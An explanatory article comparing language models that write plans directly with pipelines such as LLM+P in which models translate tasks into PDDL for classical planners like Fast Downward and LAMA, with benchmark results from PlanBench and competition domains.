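# Language models as planners and as translators for classical planners: how the two approaches compare

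## Planning problems, PDDL, planners and validators

Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that dates back to the 1960s, studies how a program can find a sequence of actions that leads from a known situation to a goal. Its standard tools are planners, general-purpose search programs that accept a task only in a formal language. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue a prompt, can be used in two ways. A user can describe the task in plain English and ask the model either for the plan itself or for a formal description that a planner then solves. Researchers disagree about how well language models plan on their own, and the evidence has changed quickly. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival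 State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that the best recent models solve about as many competition tasks as strong planners do.

### The classical planning task

Classical planning is the most basic form of the problem. The world has finitely many states, the starting state is fully known, every action has a certain outcome, and nothing but the chosen actions changes anything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, write such a task as a tuple of five parts:

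P = ⟨S, s_init, S_G, A, f⟩

S is the set of states. Each state assigns true or false to every relevant fact, so a task with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states. The initial state s_init is in S, and S_G is the set of goal states, usually specified by a short list of conditions that must all hold. A is the set of actions. The transition function f takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It applies only when the action's preconditions, the facts it requires, are true in the current state.

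A sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, a_N⟩ is a plan if the preconditions of a₁ hold in s_init, the preconditions of each later action hold in the state the previous action produced, and the state after a_N is in S_G.

Blocksworld is planning researchers' favourite small example. Blocks stand on a table in towers, and a robot arm moves them one at a time. The arm can lift a block only if it is holding nothing and the block has nothing on top. It can put a block down on the table or on another block with nothing on top. Liu and colleagues use a task with five blocks, called P1. At the start, the blocks form a single tower, which from top to bottom is b5, b3, b4, b2, b1. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b3 on b5, and b4 on b1.

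The goal doesn't specify where b2 and b5 end up. Three arrangements of the five blocks satisfy it, including a single tower with b4, b1, b2, b3 and b5 from top to bottom. Planning tasks typically have several goal states, so a plan only has to reach one of them to be scored as correct, even if it differs from a reference answer.

### The task in PDDL

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard notation for such tasks. Planning researchers introduced it in 1998 and based its core on STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. A PDDL task consists of two files.

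The domain file contains the rules, which stay the same from one task to the next. It defines the predicates, that is, the kinds of fact that can be true or false, and the actions. A Blocksworld domain file from a course at UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County) has five predicates: a block is on another block, a block is on the table, a block is clear, the arm is empty, and the arm is holding a block. It has four actions. "Pickup" and "putdown" move a block from and to the table, while "unstack" and "stack" move it from and to another block. In the same vocabulary, "unstack" looks like this:

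```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (arm-empty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (arm-empty))
               (not (clear ?x))
               (clear ?y) (holding ?x)))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, which a planner replaces with objects. With b5 for ?x and b3 for ?y, the action requires that the arm is empty, that b5 is clear and that b5 is on b3. The delete effects, marked "not", make all three of these facts false. The add effects make it true that b3 is clear and that the arm is holding b5. Facts that the effects don't mention stay the same. With five blocks, there are fifty concrete actions: five each for "pickup" and "putdown", and twenty each for "stack" and "unstack".

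The problem file describes one particular task. It lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. For P1 it is short:

```
(define (problem p1)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
  (:init (on-table b1) (on b2 b1) (on b4 b2)
         (on b3 b4) (on b5 b3) (clear b5) (arm-empty))
  (:goal (and (on b3 b5) (on b1 b2) (on b4 b1))))
```

A planner treats any fact missing from the initial state as false, so the file must state even obvious facts. If the writer of this file forgot the entry that puts b1 on the table, b1 would not be on the table in the task, and the arm could never pick it up.

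### A plan for P1

The planner that Liu and colleagues used returned a plan of twelve actions. These actions form six moves, each a lift followed by a placement. The right-hand column gives the towers after each move, from top to bottom.

| Actions | Towers afterwards |
|---|---|
| unstack b5 from b3, putdown b5 | b3–b4–b2–b1; b5 |
| unstack b3 from b4, stack b3 on b5 | b4–b2–b1; b3–b5 |
| unstack b4 from b2, putdown b4 | b2–b1; b3–b5; b4 |
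| unstack b2 from b1, putdown b2 | b1; b2; b3–b5; b4 |
| pickup b1, stack b1 on b2 | b1–b2; b3–b5; b4 |
| pickup b4, stack b4 on b1 | b4–b1–b2; b3–b5 |

Only b4 moves twice, and no plan can avoid this. It has to end up on b1, but at the start b1 is under b2, which is under b4. The arm must move b4 before it can clear b1, and it can hold only one block at a time, so it has to put b4 somewhere else and come back for it. The other four blocks must each move at least once. That makes six moves, or twelve actions, so no shorter plan exists. What difficulty the task has comes from this detour, because putting b4 straight onto b1 looks like progress but isn't possible when b4 first comes free.

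### How a planner searches

Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, not counting states in which the arm is holding a block, so a program could try them all. Ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements, and Corrêa and colleagues include tasks with up to 477 blocks, for which exhaustive search is infeasible. Planners therefore rely on a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal, and explore the states with the lowest estimates first.

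Many current planners are based on Fast Downward, which *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes in full. It works in three stages. The first translates the PDDL into a more compact form by merging each group of facts that exclude one another (a parcel cannot be in two cities at once) into one variable with several values. In Helmert's example of two parcels, three cars and a truck, this reduces 35 true-or-false facts to six variables. The second stage builds data structures that record how each variable can change and which actions apply in which state. The third searches forward from the initial state. It takes a state, applies every applicable action, estimates how far each resulting state is from the goal, and picks the next state to expand.

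A common way to compute the estimate is to solve an easier version of the task in which actions have no delete effects, so a fact stays true once it becomes true. In P1, the arm would remain "empty" after lifting a block, and a block once lifted would remain available for placing. This relaxed task takes eight actions, whereas P1 needs twelve. The four missing actions are the three putdowns and the second lift of b4. The estimate is therefore too low and misses the detour that P1 requires, but it still tends to be lower for states near the goal than for states far away, and a program can compute it quickly.

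LAMA, a planner that builds on Fast Downward and serves as a baseline in much of the work on language models, combines an estimate of this kind with landmarks. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, define a landmark as a condition that has to become true at some point in every plan. In P1, "b1 is clear" is one: nobody can put b1 on b2 without it. LAMA favours states on whose path many landmarks have already come true. It begins with a greedy search, which always expands the state with the lowest estimate and so tends to find some plan fast. It then looks for cheaper plans with a method called weighted A*, which ranks states by

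f′ = w · h + g

where g is the cost of the best known path to the state, h is the estimated remaining cost and w is a weight. A large w makes the search follow the estimate; a smaller one gives more influence to the cost already incurred. LAMA lowers w step by step, starting again from the initial state each time it finds a better plan, until it runs out of states or of time.

### Guarantees and their limits

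A planner is sound if it never returns an invalid plan, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Forward search is sound because each step applies an action whose preconditions hold, so any sequence that reaches a goal state is a valid plan. It is complete in a finite world if it records the states it has seen and continues until there are none left to explore, because it will then eventually reach every reachable state. Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models have neither guarantee when they write plans themselves.

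Both guarantees have limits that matter for later comparisons. Soundness is relative to the files, so if they describe the task wrongly, the planner returns a plan for the task described, not the one intended. Completeness doesn't limit how long a planner may take to find a plan. With half an hour and 8 GiB of memory per task, LAMA solved 204 of the 360 tasks in the benchmark of Corrêa and colleagues. Researchers call the number of tasks a planner solves within such limits its coverage.

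What counts as solving a task also varies. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires one of least cost, where a plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, or simply its length if all actions cost the same. In Blocksworld, optimal planning can be much harder than satisficing planning. Putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up always produces a valid plan and needs little computation. For P1, this method takes fourteen actions, two more than necessary, because it sets b3 on the table before putting it on b5. Finding a shortest plan for an arbitrary Blocksworld task is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

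Most domains have no such shortcut. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that, for propositional STRIPS planning in general, deciding whether a task has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of its input, with no limit on time. "Complete" here means that the problem is among the hardest in that class, which is unrelated to whether a planner is complete.

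Bylander's proof first shows that planning belongs to PSPACE, using a procedure that checks whether a plan of length N leads from one state to another. The procedure tries every possible state as the halfway point and repeats the check on each half, with length N/2. This takes an enormous amount of time but little memory. The shortest plan may be exponentially long, but repeated halving reduces its length to one in a modest number of rounds, and the procedure needs to store only one halfway state per round. The proof then translates the steps of any computation that runs in polynomial memory into planning actions, so a general and efficient planner would solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently.

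The result holds even when every action has only two preconditions and two effects. If actions can only make facts true and never false, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is easier but, as far as anyone knows, still intractable. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no method can solve every planning task quickly, though a planner or a language model could still do well on most tasks people care about.

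### What a validator checks

Checking a plan is much simpler than finding one. The usual tool is VAL, which its developers first built for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, call a plan valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. For classical tasks, VAL starts from the initial state, tests the first action's preconditions, removes its delete effects from the state and inserts its add effects. It repeats this for each later action, then compares the final state with the goal. If the plan for P1 were missing its sixth action, the putdown of b4, VAL would find a fault at the following action, because lifting b2 requires an empty arm and the arm would still be holding b4. VAL can also suggest how to repair a faulty plan, a feature its developers added for people who write plans by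 hand.

The work of validating a plan grows with the plan's length, not with the number of possible states, so a plan of several hundred steps is manageable. A positive verdict means that the plan works according to the domain and problem files. It does not establish that the plan is optimal or that the files describe the intended problem. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) note that VAL's code contains many speed optimisations, which may make its behaviour depart from the intended meaning of PDDL.

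### Three arrangements

**Direct planning** means that the language model writes the action sequence itself, given a description of the task in English or in PDDL. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for language models, describes the rules of Blocksworld in English, adds a solved example and then poses a new task. Corrêa and colleagues give the model the two PDDL files, with worked examples from other domains. No outside solver takes part, so any search happens inside the model as it generates text. A reasoning model, which produces a long reasoning trace before its answer, can try steps and discard them in that trace. Direct planning does not itself include a check that the plan is valid. Both research groups run a validator afterwards to score the answers, which they can do because they have the PDDL files. A user with only an English description has to inspect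 the plan by eye or trust it.

In **translate-then-solve**, the language model writes PDDL or another formal language, and a solver searches for the plan. In the best-known system, LLM+P (Liu and colleagues), a person supplies the domain file, the model turns an English description into the problem file, and Fast Downward finds the plan. In other systems, the model writes the domain file as well. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys about 80 papers and reports in which language models serve as modelers rather than planners. The solver guarantees that the plan fits the files, but the basic pipeline doesn't check that the translation is faithful, meaning that the files allow exactly the plans that would work in the task the user described.

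In **generate-and-test**, the model receives the task and proposes a complete plan, and an external verifier then accepts it or returns criticism, which goes into the next prompt. Kambhampati and colleagues call their version LLM-Modulo and allow for multiple critics, each checking one aspect of the plan. The model does the searching, in the sense that it proposes every candidate. If the critics are sound, any plan they accept is sound too, but completeness is not guaranteed because the loop can only find a plan that the model proposes. VAL can serve as a critic if someone has written the domain file, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models could help experts write it.

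## Language models that write the plan themselves

A language model that plans directly starts from a prompt that states the rules of the domain, the initial state and the goal, in English or in PDDL. Many prompts also contain solved example tasks; a one-shot prompt has one and a zero-shot prompt has none. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far, and adds one token to the text, usually one of the most probable.

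Suppose a model answers this way, without any preparation, for P1, the five-block tower from the previous section. When it reaches the seventh action, lifting b2 off b1, the text contains the initial state and six actions but not the current state, so the model has to work out internally that b2 is clear and the arm is empty. It also can't take back an action it has already written. If its sixth action was to stack b4 on b1, which is impossible while b2 is on b1, the answer is wrong whatever follows.

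A reasoning model can use its trace to write out steps it would otherwise have to do internally. It can record the state after each action, so that later tokens can draw on it. It can also try an action, check its preconditions, and go back if the action fails or does not help reach the goal. For P1, the model might try to put b4 on b1, note that b2 is in the way, and put b4 on the table instead. This resembles a planner's search, but nothing enforces the rules. If the model writes down a wrong state, it may base the rest of its plan on that error.

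### PlanBench

When Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench in 2022, most claims about language models' planning ability rested on everyday tasks, for which a model might recall a suitable plan from its training text. The team wanted tasks that a program could generate in any number and check without human judgement. For each domain, PlanBench has a domain file, a random task generator, and templates that turn every fact and action into an English phrase. A planner supplies reference plans, and a validator checks the answers. An expanded version from 2023 has about 26,250 prompts from two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities.

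The most cited part is a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld tasks. Each has three to five blocks and needs a plan of 2 to 16 actions. With so few blocks, a classical planner solves any of them in a fraction of a second.

In one of these tasks, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to get the orange block onto the red one. The prompt gives the rules, one solved example and the task, and ends with "My plan is as follows". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unstacked both towers and then put the orange block on the red one, which took six actions. The reference plan takes four, because the red block can stay where it is. GPT-4's plan still counts as correct because it is valid. To check an answer, a program reads one action per line, converts each line back into PDDL with the same templates, and passes the result to the validator. If the program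 can't extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong.

PlanBench has eight tests. One is writing a plan, and the others cover skills that planning draws on. The results below are GPT-4's on Blocksworld, each with a one-shot or similar prompt.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | write any valid plan | 206 of 600 |
| Cost-optimal planning | write a plan of least cost | 198 of 600 |
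| Plan verification | judge a given plan and name a fault if there is one | 352 of 600 |
| Plan execution | describe the state that a given sequence of actions leads to | 191 of 600 |
| Goal reformulation | solve the example task again, with its goal in a different form | 348 to 522 of 600 |
| Plan reuse | solve a task for which the first part of the example plan is enough | 392 of 600 |
| Replanning | write a new plan after an unexpected change | 289 of 600 |
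| Plan generalisation | continue the pattern of the example plan in a new task | 141 of 500 |

GPT-4's plan execution score helps explain its plan generation score. It named the correct resulting state in fewer than a third of cases, and a model that loses track of the state is unlikely to choose the next action well. In one variant of the goal reformulation test, the prompt contained the same task that GPT-4 had to solve, along with a valid plan, and only the order of the goal facts differed. GPT-4 still failed almost a quarter of these tasks, solving 461 of 600.

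### Scores before reasoning models

Scores on the 600 tasks rose slowly over two years as models grew larger. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports results for ten models from four companies. With a zero-shot prompt, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B did best, solving 62.6% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released after GPT-4, solved 35.5%. Adding a solved example to the prompt often lowered the score. LLaMA 3.1 405B fell to 47.3% and GPT-4o to 28.3%.

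Scores from this period depend heavily on the form of the prompt, so they are a rough guide. Valmeekam's group found that models did better with English prompts than with PDDL. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on tasks from the same set. With one example, Gemini solved 18.4% of the four-block tasks in English and 36.4% in PDDL. The PlanBench wording seems to have suited GPT-4 better than Gemini. Replacing the prompt's closing phrase with an instruction to write the plan as plain text improved Gemini's results.

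Bohnet and colleagues increased the number of solved examples from one to several hundred on their own set of small tasks, which had three to seven blocks, and found that more examples helped only up to a point. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% of the tasks with one example and about 48% with forty, then stopped improving. GPT-4 Turbo started near zero and peaked at 43% with two hundred examples.

### Models trained on plans

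Instead of putting examples in the prompt, researchers can fine-tune an existing language model on them. They have a planner solve thousands of tasks from one domain and train the model to reproduce the plans. The model then solves nearly all new tasks of the same kind. Bohnet and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemini model on Blocksworld tasks with three to seven blocks. It solved 96% of new tasks of that size, twice the score of a much larger model given forty examples in the prompt, but only 34% of tasks with 8 to 20 blocks. Training it on the larger tasks instead raised that score to 67%.

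In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) measured this decline as the number of blocks increased. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, on tasks with three to five blocks and on a simplified version of Logistics. Across both domains and three kinds of training data, the models that learned from plain action sequences reached the goal in 99.2% of new tasks. On tasks with more blocks than in training, models trained on a planner's plans reached the goal in 59% of tasks with six blocks, 31% with seven, 14% with eight and 6% with ten. Models trained on short random sequences of valid actions solved none of these larger tasks.

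To test whether such models had learned the domain's rules or only memorised sequences, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers predicted almost without error whether a given action was valid at that point in the plan, and they still worked well on tasks with six to ten blocks. They were much worse at predicting which block stood on which. The models had therefore learned part of the domain's rules, and this knowledge carried over to larger tasks, but they didn't reliably use it to plan.

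Fine-tuned models have even more trouble when the domain changes. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters did well in the domains it was trained on but produced no valid plan for any of 500 tasks from two other domains. Its actions there mostly met their preconditions, but its plans wandered or looped. A test of one small model on two new domains can't show what fine-tuning could achieve at a larger scale. Still, in all three experiments, skill at one kind of task transferred poorly to another, whereas a classical planner needs no retraining for a new domain file.

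### The first reasoning model on Blocksworld

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had run it on the 600 Blocksworld tasks with zero-shot prompts in English. It solved 587 (97.8%), while the best earlier model had solved 376. The smaller o1-mini solved 340. Because o1-preview didn't always follow the requested format, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to convert its answers into PDDL before validation.

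In a longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) also found that o1-preview solved 94% of 200 Logistics tasks. They then tested it on 110 harder Blocksworld tasks, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed 20 to 40 actions. It solved 26, most of which needed fewer than 28 actions. So its near-perfect score on PlanBench did not extend to tasks larger than those in the benchmark. Part of the drop may have come from a limit on the length of the early version's hidden traces rather than from the model's ability. The researchers suspected such a limit because the number of tokens in the traces levelled off as tasks grew.

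They also gave o1-preview 100 unsolvable tasks, each made by adding an impossible condition to the goal of a small Blocksworld task. A complete planner can prove that such a task has no plan by searching all the states. o1-preview correctly labelled 27 of the tasks unsolvable, returned a full and necessarily wrong plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for the other 19. This was an advance on earlier language models, which had almost never labelled a task unsolvable. o1-preview also did not label any of the 600 solvable tasks unsolvable.

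### Competition domains

PlanBench's 600 tasks could no longer separate good models from better ones, and they had been public since 2022. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) therefore used eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which planners may train on example tasks from a domain before the test. The researchers generated 45 new tasks per domain, 360 in all, with the competition's range of sizes. These tasks and their solutions are unlikely to be in a model's training data, although descriptions of Blocksworld may well be. The paper, from November 2025, is the first version of the study that opened the previous section, and a 2026 revision added newer models and stronger planners.

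Every model received the same prompt, which addresses it as "a highly-skilled professor in AI planning". The prompt contains the PDDL files, two solved examples from the Gripper and Logistics domains, and a short checklist, which includes using only actions that exist in the domain and giving them the right number of parameters. Models had one attempt per task and no tools, so they couldn't write and run a search program. A plan counted if VAL, the validator described earlier, accepted it.

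As mentioned earlier, the planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA stopped at its first plan, which does not affect coverage. The models had no fixed time limit, but GPT-5 answered every task within 30 minutes and Gemini 2.5 Pro within 10.

In the revised study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks, 245 of 360, followed by two planners from the 2023 competition, Scorpion Maidu with 234 and DecStar with 227. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA. Language models have only recently reached this level. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released only months before GPT-5 and which doesn't write a reasoning trace, solved 20 tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

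The first version of the study breaks its results down by domain. The last row of the table leaves out the two domains where the models did best.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Size of tasks | LAMA | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 5–477 blocks | 28 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Childsnack | 4–284 children | 18 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| Floortile | 12–899 tiles | 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
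| Miconic | 1–470 passengers | 45 | 27 | 23 | 35 |
| Rovers | 1–29 rovers | 34 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Sokoban | 1–78 boxes | 21 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Spanner | 1–474 spanners | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 |
| Transport | 3–49 vehicles | 33 | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| All eight | | 204 | 157 | 155 | 205 |
| Without Childsnack and Spanner | | 171 | 86 | 87 | 122 |

GPT-5 and LAMA solved about the same number of tasks overall, but each had a large lead in different domains. GPT-5 solved 83 of the 90 tasks in Childsnack and Spanner, while LAMA solved 33. Across the other six domains, LAMA solved 49 more tasks than GPT-5, which didn't beat it in any of them.

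The same holds for the newer results, though the gap is smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the 90 tasks in Childsnack and Spanner, against 53 for Scorpion Maidu. In the other six domains it solved 156 of 270 tasks and Maidu 181, with the model clearly behind in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. A different choice of domains could have put the planner well ahead. Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks is also small, given that each model had a single attempt per task. The results do support placing the best language model of early 2026 in the same range as strong planners on these domains, which no language model came close to two years earlier.

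All these scores are for tasks with ordinary names. The three models tested in the first version solved fewer tasks when the researchers replaced the names with random strings.

### Why the models win in some domains and lose in others

The pattern in the table reflects the weaknesses of planners as much as the strengths of language models. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners on the way, and then tightens loose nuts. Each spanner works only once. LAMA ignores delete effects when it estimates distances, so it treats spanners as reusable, which makes one spanner seem enough for all the nuts. Its estimates therefore don't favor picking up a second, and the worker can't go back for more after reaching the gate. The longest plan LAMA found in this domain has 21 actions.

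A person who reads the domain file quickly sees that the solution is to pick up every spanner along the way. This rule works for three spanners or four hundred, and it needs no search. In Childsnack, where the task is to make sandwiches for children, some of whom have allergies, a similar rule is to make the allergic children's sandwiches first, while the suitable ingredients last, and then serve everyone else. A planner without this rule may search through a huge number of equivalent orders, because the slices of bread are interchangeable. A language model that finds the rule only has to apply it correctly.

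Applying a rule without mistakes is hard when plans are long. The models in the first version of the study produced several valid plans of more than 500 actions. If errors were independent, a model would need to get about 99.86% of actions right to have an even chance of completing 500 without a mistake. Results in Miconic, where a lift takes passengers to their floors, suggest a limit to this reliability. The rule, to fetch each passenger and deliver them, is as simple as Spanner's. LAMA solved all 45 tasks, with plans of up to 1,438 actions, while GPT-5 failed ten. GPT-5 very probably had a method for these tasks, so plan length or bookkeeping is the more likely cause of its failures.

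Sokoban is difficult for another reason, the need to look ahead and compare alternatives. An agent pushes boxes onto marked squares in a grid and can't pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make the task unsolvable, and no simple rule covers every layout. GPT-5 solved 15 of 45 tasks and LAMA solved 21. This kind of search takes a lot of computation for a model that writes out every alternative in words, while a planner can examine thousands of states per second.

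### What the traces show

If models rely more on rules than on search, their traces should contain little systematic search, and some evidence suggests that they do. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) uses the traces of reasoning models playing four-in-a-row to reconstruct which moves and replies each model considered. The models looked fewer moves ahead than human players. How far ahead they looked also didn't help predict how well they played, after controlling for how many alternatives they considered. Among humans, by contrast, expertise is associated mainly with looking further ahead. Classical planning tasks don't involve an opponent, though, so the result may not fully apply to them.

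*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) examined how the reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, changed as puzzles got larger. In small puzzles, the model often found the solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. In medium-sized puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and reached the correct one late, which is useful trial and error. In large puzzles, it tended to settle on an early wrong answer and spend the rest of its trace on it. A systematic search program avoids this failure to backtrack by keeping a list of states it has yet to explore. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, and newer models can handle much larger tasks, so the sizes at which each pattern appeared are out of date.

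A long trace does not by itself show that a model searched carefully. Some researchers treat trace length as a measure of how hard the problem was for the model. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested this by training small models from scratch on the recorded steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so that the exact amount of work each problem required was known. It found that the link between trace length and problem complexity was brittle.

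### Newer models

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published results on the 360 competition tasks for a model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The nearest substitute is *PetriBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can reason about Petri nets. A Petri net is a formal description of a process in which markers move between places according to fixed rules. The benchmark includes questions about which states a net can reach, which is close to what a planner has to work out, but the language model doesn't write a plan.

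On one type of question that requires an exact answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5% at the easiest of three levels and 72.2% at the hardest, with its reasoning effort set to the maximum. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 64.8% and 22.2%. Luna's results depended heavily on how much it reasoned before answering, and at medium effort it scored only 11.2% at the easiest level. More reasoning didn't always help Claude Opus 5, which scored 82.0% at the hardest level with its effort one setting below the maximum.

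## Language models that write PDDL for a planner

When GPT-4 planned directly in 2023, it failed about two thirds of the Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, but it translated well between human languages. LLM+P, which Liu and colleagues built that year, uses the model's translation ability instead of having it plan. They argue that PDDL is in effect another language, so writing a problem file from an English description is a translation task. A planner then searches for a plan that solves the problem.

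### How LLM+P works

Before the first task, someone who knows PDDL prepares the domain file and an example that pairs an English description of a simple task with the correct problem file for it. Each new task then takes four steps.

1. The system sends the model the worked pair, the English description of the new task and a request for the new problem file.
2. The model writes the objects, the initial state and the goal in PDDL.
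3. Fast Downward reads this file together with the domain file and searches for a plan.
4. The model turns the plan back into English, or a robot carries it out.

Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that the domain file and an example problem description with its PDDL translation already exist, and that something outside LLM+P recognises when a request calls for planning.

P1, the five-block task from the first section, shows what the worked pair contributes. When GPT-4 planned directly, it proposed six moves, the fourth of which puts b2 on b5 although b3 is already there. When it wrote a problem file without the worked pair, the syntax looked right, but the file used a predicate called "empty", which doesn't exist in the domain file, and left out the fact that b1 is on the table. The prompt printed in the paper does not include the domain file, so GPT-4 could only guess that the right name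 was "arm-empty". The missing fact is a plainer mistake, because the description says that b1 is on the table. With a worked pair about a different tower of five blocks, GPT-4 wrote a file from which the planner produced the twelve-action plan.

Writing the problem file for P1 resembles translation because the description states each fact in its own short sentence, so "b5 is on top of b3" becomes `(on b5 b3)`. Everyday requests leave many facts unstated, and whoever writes the problem file has to infer those as well as translate the stated ones.

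### The 2023 experiment

Liu and colleagues took seven domains from past planning competitions and generated 20 tasks for each. They used GPT-4 throughout and gave the planner 200 seconds of search per task. They ran Fast Downward in two configurations, one that guarantees an optimal plan and another, LAMA, that doesn't.

For comparison, GPT-4 also planned directly, with and without a solved example. In a third form of direct planning, Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 listed the possible actions at each step and rated the resulting partial plans, while a program kept track of the branches.

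The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The main figures count only optimal plans, and the figures in brackets also count valid but suboptimal plans. For LLM+P, the figures in brackets are LAMA's results in the domains where the optimal planner ran out of time.

| Domain | LLM+P | LLM+P without worked pair | GPT-4 directly, with example | GPT-4 directly, no example | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
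| Grippers | 95 (100) | 0 | 35 (50) | 25 (60) | 10 (20) |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 0 | 15 (30) | 20 | 0 (5) |
| Storage | 85 | 0 | 0 (25) | 0 | 0 |
| Barman | 20 (100) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Termes | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tyreworld | 10 (90) | 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If any valid plan counts, LLM+P solved 97 of the 140 tasks, and GPT-4 with an example solved 24. The optimal plans LLM+P found, added up from the table, cover 64 of the 140 tasks, a little under half, although Liu and colleagues write that it finds them for most problems. In Barman, where a robot mixes cocktails, the shortfall came from the search, not the translation. LAMA solved all 20 problem files GPT-4 wrote, while the optimal planner finished only four in time.

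Most of GPT-4's own plans failed because they violated preconditions. In Barman, for example, it reused shot glasses without cleaning them. Tree of Thoughts did even worse. GPT-4 ranked the partial plans sensibly but often failed to recognize when one had reached the goal, and the search ran out of time on most tasks because it called the model so many times.

LLM+P failed every task in Floortile, where robots paint a pattern on a grid of tiles and can't step on tiles they have painted. GPT-4's problem files left out facts about which tiles are next to each other, so the robots had no way to get around. The file needs a separate fact for every pair of neighbouring tiles, so it is long and the model has many chances to omit one. The planner's guarantees don't help, because the task described in the file has no solution.

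LLM+P also scored 0% in every domain when GPT-4 had no worked pair, though GPT-4 may still have understood the tasks. As with P1, it probably had to guess the names in the domain file, and a single wrong name is enough to make a problem file unusable. Many later systems include the domain file in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to guess.

The team also tried LLM+P on a real robot, which had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. The planner found a plan in which the robot threw away the can on the way to the pantry, with a plan cost of 22. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot took the bottle to the pantry first and then went back for the can, which raised the cost to 31.

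These results show a large advantage for translation with GPT-4 as of September 2023, but not whether that advantage remains with reasoning models, which are much better at planning directly.

### Translating only the goal

In some applications, the model only has to translate the goal into PDDL, not write a whole problem file. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) looks at one of these, video game testing. A planning expert writes the domain file once per game, and a program can read the initial state from the game. Only the goal changes from test to test, and the testers write it in plain English.

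The three researchers work at Filuta AI, whose employees wrote the 90 test goals. People with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of them, without seeing the domain files. Half of the goals can't be expressed in the domain file. For example, it can express "Restore the player's health to maximum" but not a request to eliminate two opponents within ten seconds, because the domain doesn't represent time. The prompt contained the domain file, a list of objects and the tester's request. The model had to return either the goal in PDDL or a short explanation of why it could not be expressed.

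The study is from September 2026, but it tested six models from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 96% correct, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came last, with 92%. That gap is about three goals in a single run, too small to rank the models.

The models rarely mistranslated a goal, and more often misjudged whether the domain file could express it. The reported rates imply about 33 errors in 540 answers. In 18 of them, a model wrote PDDL for a goal that the domain file couldn't express, and in nine it rejected a goal that the file could express. The remaining six or so were faulty translations, one of which had invalid syntax.

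These scores came after some work on the prompt, so a first attempt in a new application could well do worse. An earlier prompt included the whole problem file, and accuracy fell when the initial state was long. The models also wrote PDDL for too many inexpressible goals until the prompt listed reasons a goal might be inexpressible.

### Writing the domain file

A domain file is harder to write than a problem file, partly because English descriptions usually include an action's effects but often leave its preconditions implicit. A mistake in the domain file also affects every task in the domain.

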